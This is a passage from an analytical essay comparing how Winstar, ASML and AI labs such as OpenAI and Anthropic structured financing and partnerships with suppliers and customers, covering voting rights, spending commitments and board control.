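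Winstar was also a network operator, so the case provides little evidence about control over research. Lucent had the most influence over Winstar's spending. Winstar could still sign deals with other companies, but its agreement with Lucent limited what it could gain from them, as happened with the Siemens loan.

### Terms that might have helped

Winstar had a contractual right to most of the loans it asked for. In December 2000, Lucent's vice chairman, Ben Verwaayen, told colleagues that Lucent could not refuse one of Winstar's requests, but "we can make their lives miserable for a couple of days". Winstar needed a way to get the money quickly. Lucent could have deposited several months of loan money with an independent bank, which would release it when an engineer confirmed that the work was complete. An arbitrator could have settled disputes within a week while the payments continued.

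The supply agreement also let Winstar leave if Lucent failed to provide financing. This right was of little use because Winstar could not replace the money. Regeneron's right to end its alliance with Sanofi would have been similarly hard to use in 2010.

Two other changes would have made Winstar less dependent on Lucent. The 2000 agreement could have let Winstar keep a share of any new bank loan, so that finding another lender would have given it more cash. Large purchases from Lucent could also have required approval from directors who had no ties to Lucent and had seen evidence that Winstar needed the equipment. That requirement would have been awkward for Winstar's managers too, since some of them were helping Lucent reach its sales targets.

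If Winstar had sold non-voting shares, as the chip-equipment maker ASML later did to its customers, it would have raised money it did not have to repay, but Lucent could still have delayed its loans. If Lucent had accepted these limits, it would probably have charged more for the loans or lent less. Winstar would then have had to build a smaller network or build it more slowly.

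## ASML and the customers that bought non-voting shares

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto the silicon wafers that manufacturers cut into chips. In 2012, three of its customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought 23% of its shares and promised €1.38 billion for its research, but accepted almost no say in how it ran its business. Within a year and a half, ASML had paused one of the two projects they were paying for.

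### Why ASML asked its customers to invest

ASML did not need the money. It made a profit of €1.47 billion in 2011 and ended the year with €2.7 billion in cash, according to its *Annual Report 2012*. The company told investors in slides attached to its *Form 6-K* (2012) that customers' money was "not essential as a cash resource" and that it wanted to share the risk of developing two technologies at once.

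One was extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML's most advanced machines in mass production used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and chipmakers increasingly had to print the finest patterns in several passes, which was slow and expensive. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer patterns in one pass, but nobody had yet built a light source powerful enough for mass production.

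The other was a larger wafer, 450 millimetres across instead of 300. It has 2.25 times the area, so a factory could make more than twice as many chips from each one. But ASML would have to redesign all its other machines to handle it, and would lose what it spent on the redesign if chipmakers decided not to switch.

The chipmakers needed both technologies to keep making chips smaller and cheaper, and they could not plan new factories without knowing when the machines would arrive. Intel hoped its money would bring the machines forward by as much as two years (Intel, 2012).

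### What the customers paid for

Intel signed first, on July 9. ASML announced on August 5 that TSMC had joined (ASML, 2012) and on August 27 that Samsung had completed the programme (ASML, 2012). ASML's shareholders approved the programme in September.

| Investor | Stake | Paid for shares | Promised for research, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | About €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
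| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

ASML planned to spend about €0.9 billion of the research money on EUV and €0.5 billion on 450 mm machines. Intel committed €553 million to 450 mm and €276 million to EUV. Intel alone therefore covered the planned 450 mm spending, so the money from TSMC and Samsung was presumably meant mostly for EUV.

ASML passed the full €3.85 billion it received for the shares on to its other shareholders (ASML, 2012). For every 100 shares they owned, these shareholders received €918 and kept 77 shares. The total number of shares stayed about the same, so the three customers in effect bought their stakes from the existing owners.

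The shares gave the customers a reason to fund research that would also help their competitors. ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, promised in the launch announcement (ASML 2012) that the results would be available to every chipmaker "with no restrictions", so a chipmaker that had contributed nothing could buy the same machines as Intel. But if the research added €4 billion to ASML's value, for example, Intel's 15% stake would gain €600 million.

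Intel did get some commercial advantages. It committed to buying set numbers of the new machines. In return, ASML gave it discounts for ordering early and in volume, and promised further credits if ASML missed certain deadlines. ASML also agreed, under certain conditions, to build enough capacity to meet Intel's forecast demand for 450 mm machines until 2022. Other chipmakers could buy the machines, but not necessarily at the same price or as soon.

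### Shares without ordinary votes

ASML issued the shares to Dutch foundations, one for each customer. Each foundation owned its shares and gave its customer depositary receipts, which represented the shares' financial value. The foundation could vote only when the customer told it to, which the customer could do only in exceptional circumstances.

This arrangement differs from Sanofi's duty to vote with Regeneron's board, which could protect Regeneron's managers from other shareholders. The foundations' ASML shares normally counted for neither side, so the other shareholders had more influence. An investor with 10% of ASML's shares had about 13% of the votes that counted.

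ASML listed the main exceptions in Intel's agreement. Intel could vote on:

- issuing or buying back shares equal to 25% or more of the company within a year
- a major change in the nature of the business, such as selling most of it, buying something worth a third of ASML's assets, or starting or ending an essential long-term partnership
- changes to ASML's articles of association that would particularly harm Intel or transform the business
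- a merger or break-up that would transform the business, or closing ASML down

These exceptions could change the result of a vote. Suppose ASML proposes a merger of this kind, and the other shareholders support it by 33 million votes to 27 million. If Intel casts 15 million votes against it and a simple majority decides, the merger fails by 42 million to 33 million. But Intel could not use its votes to replace the directors after an ordinary disagreement about research.

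Intel also promised not to own more than 19.9% of ASML for six years without ASML's approval. Within that limit, it could buy up to 4.99% outside the foundation and vote those shares normally. Intel would regain the votes on its other shares and could exceed the limit in certain cases where another company bought, or offered to buy, at least 20% of ASML. This would let Intel respond if a rival chipmaker tried to take control.

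A lock-up stopped the customers from selling their shares for two and a half years. After that, Intel still needed ASML's consent to sell more than 4% of its shares on a stock exchange, and Intel could not freely sell to certain competitors or customers of ASML. With limited exceptions, Intel also could not publicly support a takeover bid that ASML's boards had not recommended.

ASML already had other defences. Dutch law gave the company's supervisory board power over certain major decisions, and a separate foundation had an option to buy preference shares that would halve the voting power of the ordinary shares.

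### Research money that Intel could not withhold

ASML and Intel's *450mm NRE Funding Agreement* (2012) gave ASML "sole control of the Project" and ownership of everything it invented. ASML had to make a reasonable commercial effort to follow an agreed technical plan, but did not guarantee that the machines would work or suit Intel. It could change its cost estimates at any time. ASML and Intel's *EUV NRE Funding Agreement* (2012) had the same terms.

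Intel paid on the first day of each quarter, before ASML did the work. Each payment depended on how much Intel still owed and how much ASML expected to spend. For example, if Intel owed another €500 million and ASML expected to spend €1 billion, Intel would pay half of each quarter's forecast cost. If the forecast rose to €1.25 billion, Intel would pay 40%. Intel would still owe only €500 million, so ASML would have to cover any overrun.

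Intel could leave on 30 days' notice, but only by paying everything it still owed, so it could not threaten to withhold the next payment the way Lucent did with Winstar. The contract also gave Intel fairly little information about the project. ASML had to provide updated cost estimates and a general report on spending each year, and Intel could send in an independent auditor once a year, but only to check what ASML had spent.

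The contract also let ASML abandon the project if it reasonably decided that the technology would not work or that too few chipmakers wanted it. The companies would then look for another project to fund. If they could not agree on one, ASML could still bill Intel for the rest of the money. Before the end of 2017, however, it could do so only for years in which its total research spending exceeded a confidential minimum.

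### The 450 mm project stops

Intel's money affected ASML's priorities at first. ASML reported that it had accelerated its 450 mm research in 2012, partly because of the programme. But in December 2013, the Dutch site Bits&Chips reported that ASML had stopped the work, according to *ASML stops 450mm dead* (Demerjian, 2013). In a statement published in Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*, an ASML spokesperson described it as a pause until chipmakers made clear whether and when they wanted the machines. ASML would use the improvements that did not depend on wafer size in its 300 mm machines.

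ASML's 2012 annual report listed 450 mm technology among the main products the company was investing in, but its *Annual Report 2013* did not. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* reported that Intel's 450 mm money might go to other projects, as the contract allowed.

ASML's decision on machines for 450 mm wafers would be strong evidence of its independence if Intel had still wanted them, but reports conflict on whether it did. KitGuru's *Intel remains committed to 450mm wafers, but there will be a delay* reported that Intel had started building a factory for 450 mm development in mid-2013. But a writer for SemiWiki heard at an industry conference that Intel had taken all its resources off 450 mm because its existing factories were underused. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2014) relayed a report that Intel, TSMC and Samsung did not agree on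 how to proceed. KitGuru reported that none of the three had publicly opposed ASML's decision.

ASML may therefore never have had to refuse an investor that was determined to continue. The pause does show that Intel's €553 million could not keep a project going when industry demand for the machines was too low. ASML was free to follow demand, but it still depended on what its customers as a group would buy.

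### The EUV project continues

The main obstacle to EUV was still the light source. In October 2012, ASML agreed to buy Cymer, an American company developing an EUV source, because it believed Cymer could not afford to finish the work alone. ASML (2012) reported that the customers' programme had made the purchase easier. ASML completed the deal in May 2013.

TSMC criticised ASML even though it was a shareholder. At the conference that SemiWiki covered, TSMC showed a chart of about ten years of ASML's forecasts for the power of its light source, in which ASML had promised a huge increase each time. Samsung and TSMC were making chips in volume with EUV machines by 2019. Intel, the largest investor of the three, did not do so until 2023, which is consistent with ASML's promise to sell the technology to everyone.

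The programme was only partly responsible for EUV. ASML had delivered its first EUV test machines in 2006 and six more advanced ones in 2010 and 2011, before any of the customers invested. The new money was meant to speed up later generations of the technology.

Intel could sell its shares from March 2015. Its foundation had received 63.0 million shares in 2012, and by May 23, 2017, Intel's holding had fallen 41% to 37.3 million, according to *Intel Corporation* (2017), an entry in the register of the Dutch financial regulator, AFM. The standstill had more than a year left, but Intel was already reducing its stake, so the 19.9% ceiling was probably not what kept it from seeking control.

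The regulator's entry for Intel's foundation, AFM's *Stichting Administratiekantoor MAKTSJAB* (2017), shows that the foundation still held the actual voting rights at that date and Intel held only potential ones.

### What the design relied on

ASML's investors competed with each other, so giving Intel exclusive use of the new machines would have put ASML at risk of losing sales to TSMC and Samsung. In 2012, customers in Taiwan, where TSMC is based, accounted for 31% of ASML's sales, and customers in the United States accounted for 24%.

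The rivalry between Intel, TSMC and Samsung protected ASML more because they were all customers than because they were all shareholders. Intel owned almost two thirds of the shares in the programme and had accepted the main terms before the other two joined. Its promise to fund the 450 mm work would have stood even if ASML's shareholders had rejected the rest of the programme. But ASML was already planning to invite other customers on the same basic terms, so it had good reason to refuse Intel special control. The rivalry would have protected ASML less when all three wanted the same thing, such as lower prices.

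The customers also could not easily replace ASML. Nikon and Canon sold competing lithography machines, but ASML had delivered the industry's first EUV machines. A customer that disrupted ASML's research might have delayed its own next generation of chips. The three customers had less reason to want ASML's patents than Gilead had to want Galapagos's drugs, because Gilead could sell the drugs itself, while none of the three made lithography machines for sale.

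ASML and its customers depended on each other. ASML's largest customer accounted for 26% of the company's sales in 2012 and 39% in 2013. A customer that large could pressure ASML by postponing orders, whether or not it owned shares, and the foundations offered no protection against that.

ASML's profits let it negotiate without urgency. The customers' research money averaged €276 million a year, nearly half of what ASML spent on research in 2012 but less than a fifth of its 2011 profit. ASML could probably have paid for at least the more promising of the two projects by itself. The risk section of its 2013 report warned that it might be unable to fund the research it needed if customers did not contribute again, but companies usually list even unlikely risks there.

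A young company with one funder would struggle to get the same terms. If its only project failed, its shares might be worthless, whereas Intel would still have owned 15% of a profitable company with about €5 billion of annual sales. The funder would have more reason to demand a veto, an option on the product or the right to stop paying. It would also have less reason to let its competitors buy the results, because a stake in an unproven company is poor compensation for helping them. If the company had no other source of money, it could not easily refuse these demands.

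The foundation and the non-voting shares would be much easier to copy than the funder's promise to keep paying after the company drops the project. A foundation costs little to set up, and a funder that cares mainly about the product may be willing to give up its votes. Intel could accept the promise because ASML had other research worth funding and would still be there to do it, but a funder can't assume that about a company with a single project.

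## How the AI labs' partnerships compare

In 2019, OpenAI was a young company that would have struggled to get terms like ASML's. It needed far more computing power than it could afford, and it had one very large backer. Groza recounts in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* that Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had several large suppliers and could sell their models through competing clouds. They had also promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

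### The contracts that FTC staff examined

FTC staff collected contracts and internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic until September 2024. Their January 2025 report also gives the main sums that the companies or the press had already made public.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the lab | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
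| What the investor received | A share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |
| Cloud spending the lab promised | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

Several of the partnerships also gave the cloud company a share of the lab's revenue. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the cloud company's executives advise the lab. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

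Some partnership terms limited how the labs could sell their models. At least one lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and up to date as those it sold directly, so it could not attract customers by offering its best model only through its own service.

The cloud companies also learned much about the labs. One saw its partner's weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could work inside the other. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

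FTC staff blacked out many details in the report, including the revenue percentages, the size of the discounts on computing power and, in most cases, which company had agreed to what. The report is good evidence of what cloud companies got from AI labs, but these redactions make it much less useful for judging, for example, how independent Anthropic was of Amazon.

### OpenAI trades a vague clause for fixed dates

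Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had an unusual condition that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Because AGI is hard to define, it mattered a great deal who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved it. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, OpenAI could declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to confirm it (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, the companies largely replaced the AGI condition with dates and a cap on payments (Microsoft, 2026).

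| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Developers' access to the models through other clouds | Generally not allowed until AGI | Allowed |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel confirmed AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
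| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

A news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue. OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion on sales of $50 billion, unless its total payments had already reached an undisclosed cap. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the arrangement had always covered sales through other cloud companies. Microsoft therefore earned money even when OpenAI sold through Amazon, so Microsoft had less reason to insist on exclusivity.

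Microsoft's licence resembles Gilead's opt-in rights at Galapagos, because both cover products that did not yet exist when the companies signed. Microsoft's is broader in that it covers all of OpenAI's models through 2032, and neither company has mentioned a separate fee for each one. But Gilead's options were exclusive, so Galapagos could not offer a drug's American rights to anyone else until Gilead had turned them down. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been able to sell the same model through Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The licence therefore discourages OpenAI from developing new models much less than Gilead's options discouraged Galapagos from buying new drugs.

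The negotiations also gave Microsoft more freedom. The October agreement let it pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Microsoft also kept its rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The April announcement did not mention these methods. By June, Microsoft was building its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026), so OpenAI has to compete with a company that can use OpenAI's work.

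### Suppliers that finance their own sales

Anthropic's contracts are more like Lucent's loans to Winstar. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. That averages about $11 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion a year for Google, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage".

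As written, these terms are much stricter than Winstar's. Winstar risked only a small surcharge if it bought too much from other suppliers. If Anthropic moved its work from Amazon to a cheaper supplier, it would have to pay both.

Like Lucent, cloud companies also have a motive to generate sales. FTC staff found documents from several companies that linked investments in labs to the labs' cloud contracts, although one company had claimed publicly that the two were separate in its case. One cloud company listed the lab's future spending first among its reasons for the partnership.

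The chip company Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is the closest parallel to Lucent's loans. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Instead of cash, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent. Interest is normally 9% a year, added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes and left them outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. The rate on new notes is 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

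Other suppliers release their money in stages:

- Google could make up to $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo.
- Amazon's credit facility opens as Amazon delivers computing power, and expires thirty months after Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
- The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as it delivered its chips and Anthropic put them to use, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

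If Amazon falls behind on its deliveries, Anthropic may run short of both computing power and credit. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, amounts of computing power and chip prices in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't judge how easily it will meet the conditions.

Lucent's threats worked because Winstar had already spent the money it was asking for from Lucent and could not get it elsewhere. Anthropic is in a much better position. It had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It then sold shares to the public at $83 each and, separately, to several suppliers, and announced on November 20 that both sales had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. If Broadcom stopped accepting notes next quarter, Anthropic could pay the rent in cash.

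Part of this money replaced financing that suppliers had already promised. Google bought $10 billion of shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion, and each purchase reduced what the buyer still had to provide. The purchases didn't increase the total Anthropic got from them, but it received $12.5 billion immediately instead of waiting for the conditions to be met.

The sale resembles ImmuLogic's decision to raise money from the public, except that ImmuLogic did so before it negotiated with its partner. Anthropic had already signed its largest computing contracts, so the new money does not change their terms, but it helps Anthropic pay for them and bargain over the next ones. Zinner also cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

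### Rival suppliers

Seven companies bought shares in the private sale: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of TSMC, which had also invested in ASML. Most of them compete with at least one of the others, and none of their new shares carries ordinary voting rights. Amazon did not take part but owned 14.6% of Anthropic afterwards, slightly more than Google's 13.4%.

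As at ASML, rivalry between its investors gives Anthropic some protection. Amazon and Google would each lose a valuable customer if the other gained control of Anthropic. Anthropic also uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so it already has some experience of moving work between them.

ASML's investors, however, were its customers, while Anthropic's largest investors are its suppliers. ASML was ahead of every competitor in making the EUV machines its investors needed, whereas Anthropic's investors can rent their computing power to other companies. One cloud company told its managers that it risked little by building for its partner, because it could resell the equipment's capacity or use it internally. In Lerner and Malmendier's model of research contracts, a funder's threat to leave is more credible when the lab is easy to replace. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned investors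 that cloud providers might put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested".

Changing suppliers also takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way in December 2020. A lab that has written its software for chips available from only one company, such as Amazon's Trainium, has to rewrite part of it when it leaves that company.

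A short contract makes it easier to leave, but it can also make the supply less secure. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $45 billion to use Colossus, a data centre with Nvidia chips. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could leave for a better option, or lose the computing power, within three months.

OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft in stages. In 2024, Microsoft made an exception to its exclusivity so that OpenAI could use Oracle's data centres. In January 2025, it gave up exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing business. Microsoft dropped that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI added a partnership with Amazon in February 2026.

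The labs also depend on cloud companies for customers. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can see its prices and terms. Regeneron had almost the opposite problem with Dupixent, because Sanofi handled the price negotiations and would not show Regeneron the contracts. In both cases, the partner that sells the product has information it could use to favour its own products.

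### Who chooses Anthropic's directors?

None of the companies that supply Anthropic can elect its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to prepare for its stock market listing, sets out the voting rules. The company's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary Class A shares but no votes, except where the law requires them.

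Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects four directors, though one of those seats requires a further approval. All shareholders with general voting rights elect the other three. Through a company they set up, Anthropic's seven co-founders own a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, so they can fill those three seats. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the vote and could not elect any director without the founders' support.

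Large investors had more power over the board in most of the earlier cases:

| Investor and company | Stake | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Roche at Genentech, early 2009 | About 56% | Could take a majority of seats whenever it asked |
| Sanofi at Regeneron, 2020 | About 21% | Could help choose one independent director |
| Intel at ASML, 2012 | 15% | No vote in ordinary elections |
| Amazon at Anthropic, 2026 | 14.6% | No vote in ordinary elections |

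The protection also remains if a partner sells its stake. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so a buyer of Amazon's stake would gain votes, but never enough to outvote the founders. Regeneron needed a lock-up and detailed selling rules to stop Sanofi from transferring a large block of votes to a rival.

Limits on a partner's stake seem weaker at Anthropic than at Regeneron. Amazon holds notes that it could convert into more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.6%. It can convert them only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic, but Lichtenberg reports that Amazon "chose not to waive" this cap for the listing. If Amazon can lift the cap itself, the cap is no substitute for Sanofi's standstill, which protected Regeneron even when Sanofi wanted more shares. This weakness matters less at Anthropic than it would have at Regeneron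 because Amazon has no votes.

Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's non-voting shares with Microsoft's investment in Apple in 1997, when Apple was in serious trouble. Anthropic's case seems more like ASML's, since neither company was close to failure when it sold the shares. However, ASML's customers could vote on a few major changes, such as a large merger.

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom to refuse a takeover than the committee that negotiated with Roche. That committee had authority only to seek a fair deal for Genentech's shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. They could cite this duty if they turned down a high price.

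### Independence does not guarantee caution

The trust and the founders' share protect the people who run Anthropic from outsiders but do not determine what those people will do. Regeneron's voting agreement had the same limitation, because it could protect poor managers as well as good ones.

Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. He concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees receive a separate class of shares with votes on a few matters, and lose them if they join a competitor. The trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms, so investors cannot replace them, but they do not answer to the public either.

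He also thinks that in the filing Anthropic played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write these documents partly to attract investors, so the documents are an imperfect guide to how managers will behave. Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. But the voting rules only affect who would decide, for example, whether to delay a dangerous model, and do not require the directors to delay it.

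If the trust's four directors voted to delay a new model by six months over the objections of the other three, no investor could overturn the vote. But Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year from September 30, 2026, or roughly $35 billion every six months. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but a long delay would make these bills harder to pay and could cause it to miss the revenue targets tied to Google's money. Financial contracts can therefore give a lab a reason to release models sooner, even if no partner asks it to.

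OpenAI's experience in November 2023 suggests that staff can also defeat an independent board, especially if a partner helps them. The board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft, which had no vote, could not stop it. Microsoft agreed to hire Altman and other OpenAI employees, then pressed the board to take him back, according to Groza. He returned, and most of the directors left. FTC staff quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explaining that month how Microsoft could have continued without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

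In Hart's example, a mine owner gains little from owning the mine if nobody can replace its manager. OpenAI's board had a similar problem, and Microsoft's rights to the technology made it easier for the staff to leave. ALZA's scientists had been able to ignore a partner with formal control over them, whereas Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI but helped the staff and the chief executive, Sam Altman, prevail over the board. This does not show whether the board or Altman would have run OpenAI more safely.

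### Limits of the comparison

AI labs need far more money than the biotechnology companies did. Sanofi agreed to spend up to $1.455 billion on Regeneron's antibody research over ten years. Anthropic's commitments for the year from September 2026 average about that much every eight days. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's October filing, and Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion. Few investors besides the largest technology companies can provide this much money, although the public offering showed that the stock market can supply a good deal of it.

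An AI lab also needs computing power all the time. When Eli Lilly left its project with Repligen, Repligen lost money and a partner but still had its laboratories. If a cloud company withdrew its machines, an AI lab might have to stop training a model and might be unable to serve some customers. Here the labs are more like Winstar, which could not run its business without building a network.

Most of the biotechnology companies' partners also competed with them less directly than the AI labs' partners do. Sanofi had little experience with antibodies when it hired Regeneron. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon sells a competing series called Nova. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and admits that the resulting conflicts are hard to predict or reduce.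 Google's investment in Uber and the studies of corporate venture capital are therefore better guides to the risk of copying than the drug alliances, although those studies mostly cover startups that raised a few million dollars.

Drug regulation provides clear decision points for contracts. A company has to test a drug in several stages before a regulator will approve it, so a contract can require a funder to pay after a successful Phase II trial. US law does not require AI companies to prove in this way that each model is safe and effective before selling it, so AI contracts have to use other conditions. OpenAI and Microsoft created a panel to confirm whether AGI had been reached, then largely abandoned the idea. Anthropic's suppliers used revenue and deliveries of computing power as conditions, which are easier to measure but have little to do with whether a model is safe.

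Bargaining power can also change much faster in AI. Regeneron signed its antibody alliance in 2007 and got far better terms for new drugs in 2026, while OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement three times between January 2025 and April 2026. Microsoft also has a great deal to lose from a dispute, since Bishop reported that OpenAI brought in about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026. Lerner and Tsai found that biotechnology companies renegotiated unfavourable contracts when money became easier to raise, which suggests that AI labs would do something similar.

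A lab can also lose this power quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when its models compared less well with its competitors'. Anthropic's promises to Amazon last until 2036, so it may have to keep them long after the success that made them seem manageable.

### Lock-in or loosening ties?

FTC staff worried that the partnerships would turn labs into long-term customers of their investors. Exclusive contracts, spending commitments and the cost of rewriting software could each make it harder for a lab to leave, and a lab that needs both money and computing power may accept a longer commitment than it wants. The staff presented this as a possibility. They did not conclude that the contracts had harmed competition, a finding that would have required evidence from other companies.

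In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which fellow commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined, Holyoak agreed that the agency's description of the contracts was useful but dissented from the whole section on possible harms. Her short statement refers readers to Ferguson's concerns and does not answer the argument about lock-in. She asked instead whether contracts between cloud companies and labs might require AI products to restrict what people can say. Such a requirement would be a way to influence a lab's products without shares or an exclusive contract.

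Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry when she led the FTC, told Axios in November 2026 that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg.

Groza argues that OpenAI's looser ties with Microsoft have largely resolved the concern about its independence. By early 2025, OpenAI had found other sources of computing power and made a deal that would give it a stake in CoreWeave, a cloud company whose largest customer was Microsoft. Groza therefore thinks the CMA was right not to treat the partnership as a merger. Later events support this view, since Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing power in October 2025 and its exclusive licence in April 2026.

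Groza also compares AI partnerships with those in biotechnology. The sociologist Walter Powell found that alliances between biotechnology companies increased sharply in the 1990s, and that companies with fewer connections grew more slowly because they learned less from others. Four of the eight most valuable biotechnology companies in 1994 were among the eleven with the most research collaborations. Groza concludes that partnerships can help AI startups too, provided they are open to many companies and not exclusive.

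Powell's evidence supports having many partners more than depending on one. One of the companies had more than 100 small collaborations, which is very different from relying on Microsoft for nearly all computing power. Successful companies may also attract more partners, so partnerships may not have caused all of their growth. Groza does not think looser ties solve every problem, and worries more that a few technology companies could control access to computing power and skilled staff across the whole industry, including for labs they have not invested in.

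FTC staff's concern about exclusivity now looks less serious in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI escaped most of its exclusive terms, but their concern about spending commitments looks more serious. In January 2025, Anthropic's publicly reported minimum spending commitments were $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. By November 2026, they were $110 billion and $121.3 billion. Anthropic could afford much more by then and had other suppliers, but it had also committed far more of its future budget to two companies that sell competing models.
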